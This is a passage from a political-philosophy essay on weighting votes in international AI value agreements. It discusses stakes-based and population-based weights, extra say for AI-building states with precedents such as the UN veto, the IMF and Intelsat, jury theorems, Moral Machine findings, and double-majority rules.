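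Negotiation without a formula can distort influence even more. Thomas Christiano, who also defends power in proportion to stakes, uses climate talks as an example in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024). The average Bangladeshi has far more at stake in the fairly near future than the average American, so proportionality would give Bangladesh more say, leaving aside differences in population. But the side with less to lose if talks fail can walk away more easily, so it tends to have more bargaining power. In talks on AI, a country that depends on foreign systems and cannot test them may badly need common rules, while the United States can do without them. Adoption by consensus doesn't correct this imbalance, but weighted votes could if states ever agreed on the weights.

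### Everyone who might be affected

The main problem with the all-affected principle is that who is affected depends on what people decide. An AI agreement that doesn't mention data workers, for example, will have little effect on them. If only those affected by the final agreement may take part, nobody can know who should take part until it is written. Drafters could also keep a group out by leaving its concerns off the agenda.

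Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect. He accepted that this could mean giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". As a second-best, he suggested either a limited world government that would hear appeals from people affected by states where they had no vote, or international law requiring states to compensate them.

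Koenig-Archibugi tries to make the principle less sweeping. He argues that early decisions restrict later ones, so the later ones can affect only a smaller group. Once an organisation has set up a project with a fixed budget and fixed beneficiaries, the officials who run it can't do much to anyone else. His reply works well for projects like that, but an AI value agreement comes earlier in the process. It helps decide which problems deserve attention, and Koenig-Archibugi grants that decisions of that kind presumably affect virtually everyone.

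Including everyone doesn't require giving everyone equal weight, since some people could still have larger stakes than others. But without an agreed way to measure these differences, equal weight is the most natural default, which leads back to the case for equal persons. Goodin gives another reason for equal weight. If a body decides many different matters, each person will have a lot at stake in some and little in others, so one vote each is roughly fair. He thinks this reasoning fails for single-purpose bodies, such as a water board, where some people may have more at stake in every decision.

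A broad AI value agreement is probably closer to the first kind of body. A clause on jobs matters most to a call-centre worker, one on surveillance to a dissident, and one on languages to a Tuvaluan. A separate agreement on the treatment of data workers would be more like the water board, and giving the workers in Nairobi no more say than anyone else would be hard to justify.

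## Extra weight for the states that build AI

A text on how AI should behave would make little difference if the companies that build AI ignored it, even if Tuvalu, India and every data worker in Nairobi supported it. Equal votes, population weights and weights based on stakes don't give those companies' home countries any extra weight for building AI. This is the main reason to consider giving more say to states that build advanced AI.

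### The argument from compliance

The argument goes like this:

1. An agreement that changes nothing has little claim to respect.
2. An AI value agreement changes something only if the states where companies build AI comply with it.
3. Those states will comply only if they have more say than others.
4. Therefore, an AI value agreement has much claim to respect only if those states have more say.

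Something like the first premise is common among philosophers of international institutions. Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, counts a decision process as legitimate when people have a duty to comply with its decisions because of their source, whatever their content. One possible ground for that duty is that the institution brings about morally desirable action and needs compliance to do so, but he also lists democracy and consent. Two powerful governments could change a great deal by agreeing with each other, but that alone wouldn't give anyone else a duty to respect their agreement. The premise is plausible if it means only that results are necessary for legitimacy.

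The second premise depends on where companies build AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable new models by country, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where computing power for AI has gone since 2022. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put the share owned by all Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

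| Measure of capability | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025 (95 in total) | 50 | 30 |
| Computing power by location | 72% | about 10% |
| Computing power by owner | at least 71% | just over 5% |

South Korea released five of the models, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom released one each. The United States would have a majority of the votes under any of these measures. China's share would range from 32% if votes were based on models to about 5% if they were based on ownership, so states would also have to negotiate which measure to use.

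These figures support the second premise for values that developers have to build into a model, such as admitting that it isn't human. They support it less well for values about how people use AI. The Australian and Dutch governments could have stopped their faulty welfare systems without help from the United States or China. Large markets can also influence developers abroad. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how European Union rules spread to other countries, although they worry that poorer countries then have to adopt rules that don't suit them.

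### Would more say bring compliance?

The third premise is probably the weakest. In 2024 the United States led the drafting of the General Assembly's resolution on trustworthy AI, although it has one vote there, as Tuvalu does, so it doesn't always need extra votes to take part. It has also stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, even though a 1994 agreement reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. The Clinton administration signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved it. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, attributes the American absence to the lack of weighted voting, but the reserved seat already offered the United States a special position.

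The first and third premises are also in tension. If states had votes in proportion to the computing power they host, the United States could write any text alone. It would presumably comply, but mostly because it was already willing to do everything the text required. Such an agreement changes very little, so by the first premise it deserves little respect.

The tension is smaller when several builders would accept a restraint but none wants to accept it alone. For example, the United States might agree to test its models more slowly and carefully if China did the same. An agreement could change what both do, and each would want a guarantee that the other couldn't rewrite the terms. That is a good argument for letting each veto changes to its own commitments, but a much weaker one for giving them extra votes on what everyone else should value.

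### The veto, the Fund and Intelsat

The veto in the UN Security Council is the closest precedent for the argument from compliance. A substantive decision there needs votes from nine of the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can block it. The founders wanted to keep the great powers inside the organisation, because the United States had never joined the League of Nations, and Germany, Japan and Italy had left it. When smaller states attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them to show that defeating the veto would destroy the Charter.

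The veto has been fairly successful at keeping its holders in the UN, but much less so at making them comply with the Charter. Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began. Critics also object that the list of permanent members reflects the world of 1945. It excludes India and all African and Latin American countries, and changing it requires the consent of all five permanent members. A similar list for AI could go out of date much sooner. One drawn up in 2015 might well have left out some of today's leading builders.

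At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mostly on quotas, which also determine how much each member pays in. This arrangement was meant to reassure the countries whose money the Fund would lend. Changing the quotas requires 85% of the votes, and the United States has about a sixth of them, so it can block any change. In 2010 the members agreed to shift quota shares towards emerging economies, but the reform didn't take effect until 2016 because the US Congress took five years to approve it. China still has only about 6% of the votes, though it makes up roughly 17% of the world economy. Forethought notes that developing countries complain that their small share of the votes leads to overly strict conditions on their loans.

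Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, tied votes to a technology more directly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its history. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Members invested in the system and had votes in proportion to their expected use of it, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The estimate included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico counted.

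The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the agreement ensured that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European votes were necessary. If members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets and launches, so that Europe couldn't block them indefinitely.

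The United States could have built the satellite system alone. It chose to share control because it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and imposing a system would have undermined both. Its partners accepted American dominance only as an interim arrangement. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the satellites. They also provided for an assembly in which each country had one vote, in addition to the bodies with weighted voting. The Soviet Union stayed outside and launched a rival system, which remained small.

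Intelsat shows that a technological leader will sometimes accept less control in return for wider support. However, both Intelsat and the Fund gave votes to members that had put money into a common pool. A country that hosts data centres hasn't shared them with other countries. Votes in proportion to investment might suit a joint project to build advanced AI, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes such a project, modelled largely on Intelsat. This voting system suits a statement of values less well, because AI also affects people in countries that invested nothing.

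Extra votes for some states may also make others less willing to comply. Forethought's review lists easier recruitment of powerful states among the strengths of weighted voting, and lower compliance among its weaknesses. This is a generalisation from other fields, but it weakens an argument for extra votes that relies on compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a milder arrangement, in which 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology but each board member has one vote. A similar rule for AI would guarantee seats to the states that build it without letting them outvote everyone else.

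### Good reasons to concede votes, but no right to them

The main objection to the argument is that its three premises, even if true, would show only that weaker states might be wise to concede extra votes, not that stronger states have a right to them. This objection applies however much the concession would achieve.

Christiano illustrates the difference with the example of someone drowning in a pool. A bystander who could easily save them demands a very high price first. The drowning person would be sensible to agree, but the bystander already had a duty to help and is taking unfair advantage by charging for it. Christiano thinks such an agreement creates little obligation to pay.

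If states with AI developers already have a duty to stop those developers from seriously harming people abroad, they can't fairly demand extra votes in return for doing so. International law already recognises a duty of roughly this kind. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. It is unclear how far this duty covers AI companies, but it would be odd to give a state extra votes for promising to respect it.

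The comparison with the drowning swimmer is weaker where no such duty exists. The United States probably doesn't owe Tuvalu a model that speaks fluent Tuvaluan, so offering to have its companies build one in return for a concession would be ordinary bargaining. Many AI value agreements combine protection from harm with promises of help, and the objection applies more to the clauses on protection.

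Capability may therefore be a better basis for duties than for votes. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, for example, developed countries should take the lead in cutting emissions, partly because they have more means to do so, but each country has one vote. An agreement on AI values could likewise call for more testing and openness from the countries with the largest developers without giving them more say over its text.

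A defender of extra weight can reply that responsibility without control is also unfair. If the other 191 states could decide what American and Chinese companies must do, they would get much of the benefit and bear little of the cost. They might reasonably ask for careful testing, but they might also ask for free access to every model. It seems wrong for a majority to impose such large costs on two countries.

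A state should have control over the burdens it takes on, and it largely does already, because it can ignore a recommendation or refuse to ratify a treaty. The United States' responsibility for what American companies do gives it a claim to be heard on the rules for those companies, but not a larger say on how India's police should use AI or which values the text should put first.

Countries that build AI might also deserve extra weight because they presumably understand it better. Christiano thinks unequal power can be defensible if it helps the whole international community make good decisions, and he accepts a role for experts as long as they serve the aims of those they advise. But most of the relevant knowledge is in companies and laboratories rather than foreign ministries, and it concerns how AI systems work more than what they should value. States can get much of the benefit of this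 knowledge by consulting experts from the builder countries, as the UN's scientific panel already allows.

### How capability counts when votes are equal

Powerful states often don't need extra votes, because they can threaten to leave. The best-documented case is the creation of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the early 1990s. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, its predecessor, worked by consensus, so on paper every member could block a decision. Christiano describes how the United States and the European Community got what they wanted anyway:

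1. They wanted new agreements on intellectual property and services, which many developing countries opposed, and only weak limits on farm subsidies.
2. Together they had about half the world's economic output, though far less than half its people, so they could do without the old system more easily than others could.
3. They planned to leave the old agreement and create a new one that included everything they wanted.
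4. Developing countries could accept the whole package, or lose the trade benefits of the previous 40 years. They accepted.

No state broke the consensus rule in the GATT/WTO, but *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) says that power outside the rules was "invisibly weighting the process", and calls consensus there "organized hypocrisy". According to Steinberg, powerful states kept the formal equality because negotiating under it gave them useful information about what others would accept.

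Christiano thinks that, other things being equal, a country's bargaining power should grow with its population but not with its wealth. At the WTO, as in the climate talks he uses as an example, the side with less at stake had more power. Among people of similar means, this problem is partly offset because those who care less about an issue usually put less effort into it. But a rich state can send far more negotiators than a poor one even when it cares less about the agreement.

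The same pressure could work in talks on AI. At the WTO the threat was to withhold access to markets, and in AI talks it could be to withhold access to chips, models or training. A government that relies on American models or places on Chinese training programmes has reasons not to object strongly to a text the supplying country wants.

Christiano prefers state consent to majority voting because he thinks a majority of states, or of people across several countries, could impose laws that don't fit a society's own institutions. But he would limit the freedom to refuse. When states need to cooperate to achieve a morally urgent aim, such as preventing widespread human rights abuses, a state that stays out owes the others an adequate explanation. It can't simply deny the science or leave the burden to everyone else, and if it does, the others may pressure it.

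An American refusal to join an AI agreement could pass this test if the government argued in good faith that the text would fail and another approach would work better. Refusing to join unless the country received extra votes would be much harder to justify. In practice, however, few countries can put much pressure on the United States.

The philosopher David Lefkowitz (2016) disputes part of this picture in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, arguing that the distribution of authority matters more than how much effort each state puts into negotiations. When states' stakes differ, he thinks the real advantage of a system based on their consent is that each can decide whether to join. That freedom protects Tuvalu from terms it can't accept, but it is worth much more to a country with good alternatives, which is why the threat to leave worked at the WTO.

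Small states also have trouble keeping up with negotiations. Rich countries sent large teams of lawyers and economists to the trade talks, while some poor ones could barely afford a single representative, and some didn't realise how weak the promised limits on farm subsidies were. Christiano suggests sharing information more widely and forming coalitions, which spread the cost of expertise. But richer countries broke up some coalitions by offering small side payments to individual members, and some of the poorest states felt that groups led by India, China and Brazil didn't represent them.

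Many states haven't even been present to object. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN in 2024 and found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of them, while only seven countries belonged to all. The count left out UNESCO's recommendation and the General Assembly's resolutions, which had far wider participation. Participation seems to have improved since then, with 92 countries signing the New Delhi Declaration and 111 newcomers at the Geneva Dialogue by Guterres's count. But those figures measure signatures and attendance, not how many governments influenced a text.

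Formal weights might at least make this power visible and limit it, as the 40% cap did at Intelsat. This would be an improvement if the powerful states gave up some of their informal power in return. They probably wouldn't, because a state with 40% of the votes can still threaten to leave. The extra votes would then add to an advantage that Okolo and Raji describe as self-reinforcing, because AI investment brings influence over the rules and that influence protects the investment.

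### Outvoting the builders, or leaving it to them

The General Assembly has already outvoted the United States, the country with the most computing power, on a question about AI. In February 2026 it appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining and 72 states not voting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States had asked for the vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. The American representative invoked sovereignty and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held at all.

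If votes had been weighted by computing power, the United States could have blocked the appointments alone. Under the Assembly's rule its objection didn't change the result, and the panel presented its first report in July. This is some evidence against the claim that nothing happens without the support of the states that build AI. But the panel only assesses existing research, so it didn't need anyone to comply. It also depends on what developers publish, and Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, so although the panel can work without American support, it might work better with it.

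The opposite approach is to let a few governments and companies agree first, as in the Paris Call of November 2026. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the first signatories, but the United States and China were not. Company signatures can bring some compliance without giving the companies' home states more votes, although a company can presumably drop a voluntary promise more easily than it can ignore a law.

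Direct talks between the United States and China involve the two governments whose compliance matters most. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. If both countries kept this promise, it could protect more people than many texts supported by 193 states. The two countries are entitled to bind themselves, but an agreement between the two strongest states would not by itself give India or Tuvalu a reason to follow the same standard.

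## What a vote on AI values expresses

Suppose India and Tuvalu both vote for a clause requiring AI systems to admit they aren't human. Each government might mean that the clause would be good for its people, that it is morally right, or that it fits its people's way of life. The right voting weights depend on which of these a vote is supposed to express.

The simplest case is a vote that expresses a state's interests. If a yes means "this would benefit our people", India's vote concerns far more people than Tuvalu's, and it would be strange to weight the two equally. Larger stakes should also count for more where they can be measured. For votes of this kind, there is little case for one state, one vote, and weights should be roughly proportional to population, or somewhat flatter if people in large countries disagree more among themselves.

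### Votes as moral judgments

A government might instead be judging that a principle is right, as a juror judges that a defendant is guilty. Accuracy then matters more than population, although having more voters can make a group more accurate. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved this in 1785 in what people now call the jury theorem.

Suppose a proposal is either right or wrong, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of judging it correctly. A majority of three voters is correct if all three are (0.6³ = 21.6%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%), for a total of 64.8%. With 11 voters, the majority is correct about 75% of the time, and with 101 voters, about 98%. The effect reverses if voters are usually wrong. If each has a 40% chance of being correct, a majority of 101 voters is correct only about 2% of the time.

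The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the theorem's main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. Someone who thinks that moral claims are neither true nor false can't use the theorem unless "correct" means something weaker, such as what well-informed people would accept.

The theorem also requires voters to judge independently, because the gain in accuracy comes from their mistakes cancelling out. If 100 of the 101 voters copy the other one, the majority is right only as often as that one voter, 60% of the time. The table applies this to the UN General Assembly, assuming each independent judgment has a 60% chance of being right.

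| How the 193 states vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Equal votes, each state judging independently | 99.8% |
| Votes in proportion to population, each state judging independently | about 80% |
| Equal votes, each of the UN's five regional groups voting as one | 67% |
| Equal votes, more than half of all states voting as one bloc | 60% |

Population weighting does worse than equal votes here because India and China have 35% of the weight, so when both are wrong, the majority nearly always is too. Bloc voting can reduce accuracy even more than unequal weights. If the Group of 77, which includes most UN members, always voted together, the Assembly would be no more accurate than one state. Real blocs vote together less consistently than this, and the regional groups exist mainly to share out seats on UN bodies.

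Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters notoriously violate the independence condition, and they prove a more modest theorem in which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that independence and competence are in tension. For example, if every delegation reads the same report from the UN's scientific panel, each may judge AI better, but they will also tend to repeat the report's mistakes.

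### Weights that follow competence

Equal votes are best only if the voters are equally good judges. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied groups whose members have the same objectives but differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, give the best weights for independent voters when either answer is equally likely to be correct beforehand. A voter who is right with probability *p* should have a weight proportional to

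log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A voter who is right 90% of the time should get about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. In a group with one 90% voter and four 60% voters, a majority vote with equal weights is right about 79% of the time. With this weighting, the 90% voter outweighs the other four combined, so the group is right 90% of the time.

Population doesn't appear in the formula. On Condorcet's assumptions, a majority vote among 9,362 Tuvaluans would almost never be wrong, so India's judgment would be practically no more reliable for drawing on a billion more people. If those assumptions fail because people in a country share the same sources and prejudices, adding more of them doesn't help much either.

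Weighting votes by competence is difficult because assemblies can't check which governments have been right about human dignity, as they could check a weather forecaster's record, and each government would rate itself highly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a partial way around this. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about their values, and participants were then asked which of two values was wiser in a particular situation, such as advising someone who is considering an abortion. Values from women who had sought such advice often ranked highest, although nobody had named these women as experts beforehand. States could likewise compare principles without ranking countries, but 193 governments would probably find it harder than Americans to agree on what is wise.

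### How many independent judgments do states make?

The best data on moral differences between countries come from the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose who should die, such as either three elderly pedestrians or two adults and a boy in the car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

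Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with more than 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers. They found three large clusters that roughly matched geography and culture, and called them Western, Eastern and Southern. This suggests that 193 equal votes represent far fewer than 193 independent moral judgments. There could still be more than three, because countries within a cluster differ and the clustering method would have produced groups from almost any data.

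Equal votes probably draw on more moral traditions than population-weighted votes, because weighting by population concentrates votes in a few governments. This is an argument for one state, one vote, but only if governments vote according to what they think is right.

In *The Law of Other States*, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein used the jury theorem in a similar way to ask when courts and legislatures should learn from decisions elsewhere. They set three conditions: the other states must be making a judgment based on their own information, they must be similar in relevant ways, and they must decide independently of one another.

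UN votes on AI often fail the first condition. The United States, for example, objected to the UN's scientific panel over the UN's mandate, and we can infer little from that about what it thinks AI should value. Governments also trade votes for other things. The economists Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele found in 2008 that some forms of American aid had bought support in the General Assembly. Votes cast in return for aid contain no information about right and wrong, however many are counted.

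Some votes on AI values may still be sincere judgments, particularly where a government has little to gain. A country without AI companies or a large surveillance system might be a better judge of rules on AI surveillance than one with both. But a voting rule counts sincere votes the same as any others, so the jury theorem only modestly supports equal votes.

### Votes that speak for a culture

A vote could also represent a people's way of life. Tuvaluans have their own language, history and customs, and AI systems built elsewhere could fail to reflect any of them. UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity includes a principle of equal dignity and respect for all cultures. If a vote represents a culture and all cultures deserve equal respect, it seems that each culture should have an equal vote, however few people belong to it.

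India is the hardest case for this argument. Its 2011 census listed 121 languages with at least 10,000 speakers each, which is more than the population of Tuvalu. Nearly 1.5 million people in India speak Bodo, about 160 times as many as live in Tuvalu, but they share one vote with the rest of the country. Diaz and Madaio (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that larger populations tend to contain more communities, divided by religion, caste, nationality and other things, whose values may conflict. They were criticising the use of a single measure of quality for AI models, but a single national vote hides the same conflicts.

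Population weighting wouldn't solve this, because India would still vote as a block. A heavier vote might even strengthen a national majority whose culture threatens that of Bodo speakers.

Other cultures get several votes because history divided them among several states. Spanish is an official language in 20 UN member states, while the Kurds, who number some 30 million, have no state at all. Yugoslavia had one vote until it broke up in the 1990s, and the countries that replaced it now have six. The cultures there hadn't multiplied by six. (Language is also an unreliable guide to moral views. In the Moral Machine data, Spain fell in the Western cluster with Portugal, while Latin American countries formed their own group in the Southern one.)

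Equal votes protect small cultures that have a state. That is better than protecting none, but it is a poor reason to say the rule treats cultures equally. Even for Tuvalu the protection is weak, since the other 192 states can outvote it every time.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies voting rules that give groups a limited veto. A group can block options it rejects, up to a share of all options equal to its share of the electorate. Suppose states were choosing among 1,000 possible texts. The 37 UN members with fewer than a million people could together block about 190 of them if each state counted equally, but only one or two under population weights. To do so, they would have to agree on which texts were worst. Tuvalu alone could block only about five, even with equal weights.

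### What changes when researchers change the weights

Researchers have used the Moral Machine data to test ways of combining moral views, and the weight given to each person has often been a side effect of the method. The original study did not deliberately weight countries in its worldwide averages. Among the 130 countries in the cluster analysis, the number of respondents ranged from 101 to 448,125, so in a pooled average one country could count over 4,000 times as much as another. Respondents also chose to take part, and many were probably young men interested in technology.

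*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) presents a system that makes ethical decisions by averaging the estimated preferences of 1.3 million respondents, which again favours the countries with the most respondents. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer and colleagues, 2023) criticises this kind of averaging because it can give minorities less influence than their share of the population.

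*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024), which used actual population figures, compared two formulas for choosing among proposals. One multiplies each group's benefit by its voting power and adds up the results. The other, the Nash product, raises each group's benefit to an exponent equal to its voting power and multiplies the results, so it penalises proposals that leave a group with very little.

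Suppose one proposal saves three equally large groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. Moore and colleagues asked Americans which of several such proposals was the best compromise. When the formulas disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. When participants also saw charts of the options, between 67% and 76% matched the product.

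They then applied both formulas to Moral Machine scores, taking five countries at a time and using each country's UN population figure as its voting power. The formulas gave different results in 89 of 12,600 comparisons, or 0.7%. For Italy, Colombia, the United Arab Emirates, Panama and Slovenia, the sum gave priority to saving more lives, while the product gave priority to saving humans over animals.

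Both formulas used the same population weights, so this result doesn't show whether equal weights would have changed the outcome. But the weights could matter a great deal to small countries, because the Nash product protects small groups only if they have a reasonable weight. In a worldwide Nash product with population weights, a proposal that cut Tuvalu's benefit from 101 to 1 could still win if it raised India's by 0.003%.

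Figures from *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of weights for four countries. Of the 117 countries ranked, the one with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. The last two columns average the four countries' scores, first with equal weights and then weighted by population.

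| Preference for sparing | US | China | Japan | Mexico | Equal average | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The two averages differ most clearly on sparing the young, because China has 70% of the four countries' people and a relatively weak preference for doing so. But a low score means a weaker preference than elsewhere, not a preference for sparing the old. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with 70,000 participants, found the same pattern of answers to three dilemmas in every country, though its strength varied. For questions like these, the choice of weights probably has more effect on how strongly a principle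 should count against others than on whether to adopt it.

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) trained a model of moral preferences for each of 197 countries and gave each model one vote, regardless of population. Across 100 decisions chosen to produce disagreement, they compared picking the most popular option every time with rules designed to give each group of countries its fair share of wins. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly. Even with equal votes, then, the same countries can lose on every clause of an AI value agreement. They also trained a single model on the same number of answers from each country, and its choice matched the most popular option in 84% of cases.

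The most hopeful result comes from Dong and colleagues, who built 60 test cases, each with 137 countries and 100 possible policies. Every case contained at least one policy that all 137 countries approved, so the countries' weights didn't matter. However, they inferred approval from the countries' estimated preferences, partly by counting each country's highest-ranked policies as acceptable. Stricter thresholds might have left no policy that everyone approved.

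None of these studies compares equal weights with population weights across all countries, and none covers privacy, human oversight or most of the other subjects of an AI value agreement. Asking people whom a car should hit is also an odd way to test how they want AI to behave.

### Rights that no majority should decide

Moral Machine respondents were somewhat more willing to spare executives than homeless people. Hardly anyone would want a car to act on this preference, even if a majority supported it under every voting rule. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues more generally that preferences are facts about people, that they may come from prejudice, and that adding them up can't turn them into a reason to think something is right.

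This objection is strongest for basic rights. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled that schools couldn't force children to salute the flag, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote; they depend on the outcome of no elections." If people have a right not to be tortured or arbitrarily imprisoned, they have it even when the states that would allow such treatment have most of the votes or most of the people. An agreement on AI values that endorsed such treatment would not deserve respect, however the votes were weighted.

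The philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the best-known reply in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He argued that people who care about rights still disagree about what those rights are, so someone has to decide, and taking the decision away from voters only gives it to someone else. Jackson's own court decided the flag case by six votes to three, and it had reached the opposite result three years earlier by eight to one. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions.

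Disagreement of this kind is especially common with AI, because most rights are older than the technology. Governments can accept a right to privacy but disagree about whether it forbids live facial recognition in public places, or accept a right to a fair hearing but disagree about whether the judge has to be human. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age, which it saw as a matter of equal treatment. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

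Waldron's reply doesn't make every right negotiable. A ban on torture leaves little to interpret, and states could exempt such prohibitions from any later vote on AI. But someone would have to settle the harder cases. If states left them to an international court, they would still need to decide how to choose its judges. Judges of the International Court of Justice, for example, need a majority in both the General Assembly, where Tuvalu and India have one vote each, and the Security Council, where Tuvalu usually has none.

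## Rules that combine states and people

States that can't choose between counting governments and counting people could count both. They could require a majority of each, known as a double majority, or combine the two counts into a single set of voting weights. Reformers have proposed both kinds of rule for the UN, and the European Union passes most of its laws by a double majority.

### The European Union's two counts

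Ministers from the 27 member governments vote in the Council of the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* sets out the usual rule, which governs about 80% of EU legislation. A proposal passes if it meets two conditions:

- At least 55% of member states, now 15 of 27, vote for it.
- Those states have at least 65% of the EU's population.

An abstention has the same effect as a no, whereas the UN General Assembly leaves abstentions out of the count.

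Under these conditions alone, Germany, France and Italy could block any proposal, because they have about 47% of the EU's people. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that a blocking minority must therefore include at least four states. If only three vote no, the proposal passes however many people they represent.

For the UN's 193 members, the same thresholds would require support from 107 states with 65% of the people. The 117 votes for the UN's AI panel would have met the threshold for states. India and China together have almost exactly 35% of the people, so their ability to block a text by themselves could depend on the latest population estimate. The four-state rule would solve this, since they would need two more states to block it.

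The EU has a stricter threshold of 72% of the states for proposals that don't come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or from its foreign policy chief. This is arguably the closer model for the UN, because governments draft the UN's texts themselves, and it would require 139 states.

Most EU laws also need the approval of the European Parliament, which citizens elect directly. Its seats follow degressive proportionality, which means larger states have more seats but fewer per inhabitant. The EU treaty gives every state between 6 and 96 seats. Germany has 96, or one for about 870,000 people, and Malta has 6, or one for about 92,000.

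The treaty doesn't include a formula for the states in between, so politicians negotiate the numbers. In 2011 a group of mathematicians proposed one, in which a state with population *p* would get

5 + *p*/*d* seats, rounded up, to a maximum of 96

with *d* chosen so that the total comes out right. The five seats represent the state and the rest represent its people. Politicians have so far preferred to keep negotiating.

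### Tiers and triads for the UN

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, proposed a degressive system for the whole world in *World Peace through World Law* (1958). They wanted a General Assembly that could make binding law on disarmament. Baratta explains in *The Clark-Sohn Plan* that the Assembly's members would be elected representatives who voted on their own judgment, not diplomats under instructions.

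Clark and Sohn sorted countries into tiers by population and gave every country in a tier the same number of seats. *The General Assembly* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) describes a version for the 99 UN members of 1960. The four largest countries had 30 seats each in a chamber of 568, and the next eight had 15 each. That gave the 12 largest countries one seat for every 9 million people, and the other 87 one for every 3 million.

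Tiers are easy to understand, but they produce large jumps in voting power. In Lopez-Claros and colleagues' updated version, every country with more than 300 million people has 5.3% of the votes, so the United States and India have equal shares. Indonesia, which had 286.3 million people at the end of 2025 according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, has half that share, so another 14 million people would double its vote.

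Richard Hudson, who ran the Center for War/Peace Studies in New York, proposed the Binding Triad. Resolutions of the General Assembly would become binding if they won three majorities at once: of states, of population and of contributions to the UN budget. Some descriptions set each at more than half. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, puts each at two thirds, in which case any of these groups could block a resolution:

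- the 65 smallest states, with 0.9% of the people
- India and China, with 35% of the people
- the United States and China, which pay 42% of the budget under the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024).

A triad would therefore give the two countries that build most advanced AI a joint veto, even without mentioning AI. WFM Canada proposed a milder rule that drops the budget test. A resolution would need the support of two thirds of the states voting, and the supporting states would need to have at least half of the world's people. The seven most populous countries could still block a resolution together, and so could the 65 least populous.

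### Schwartzberg's average

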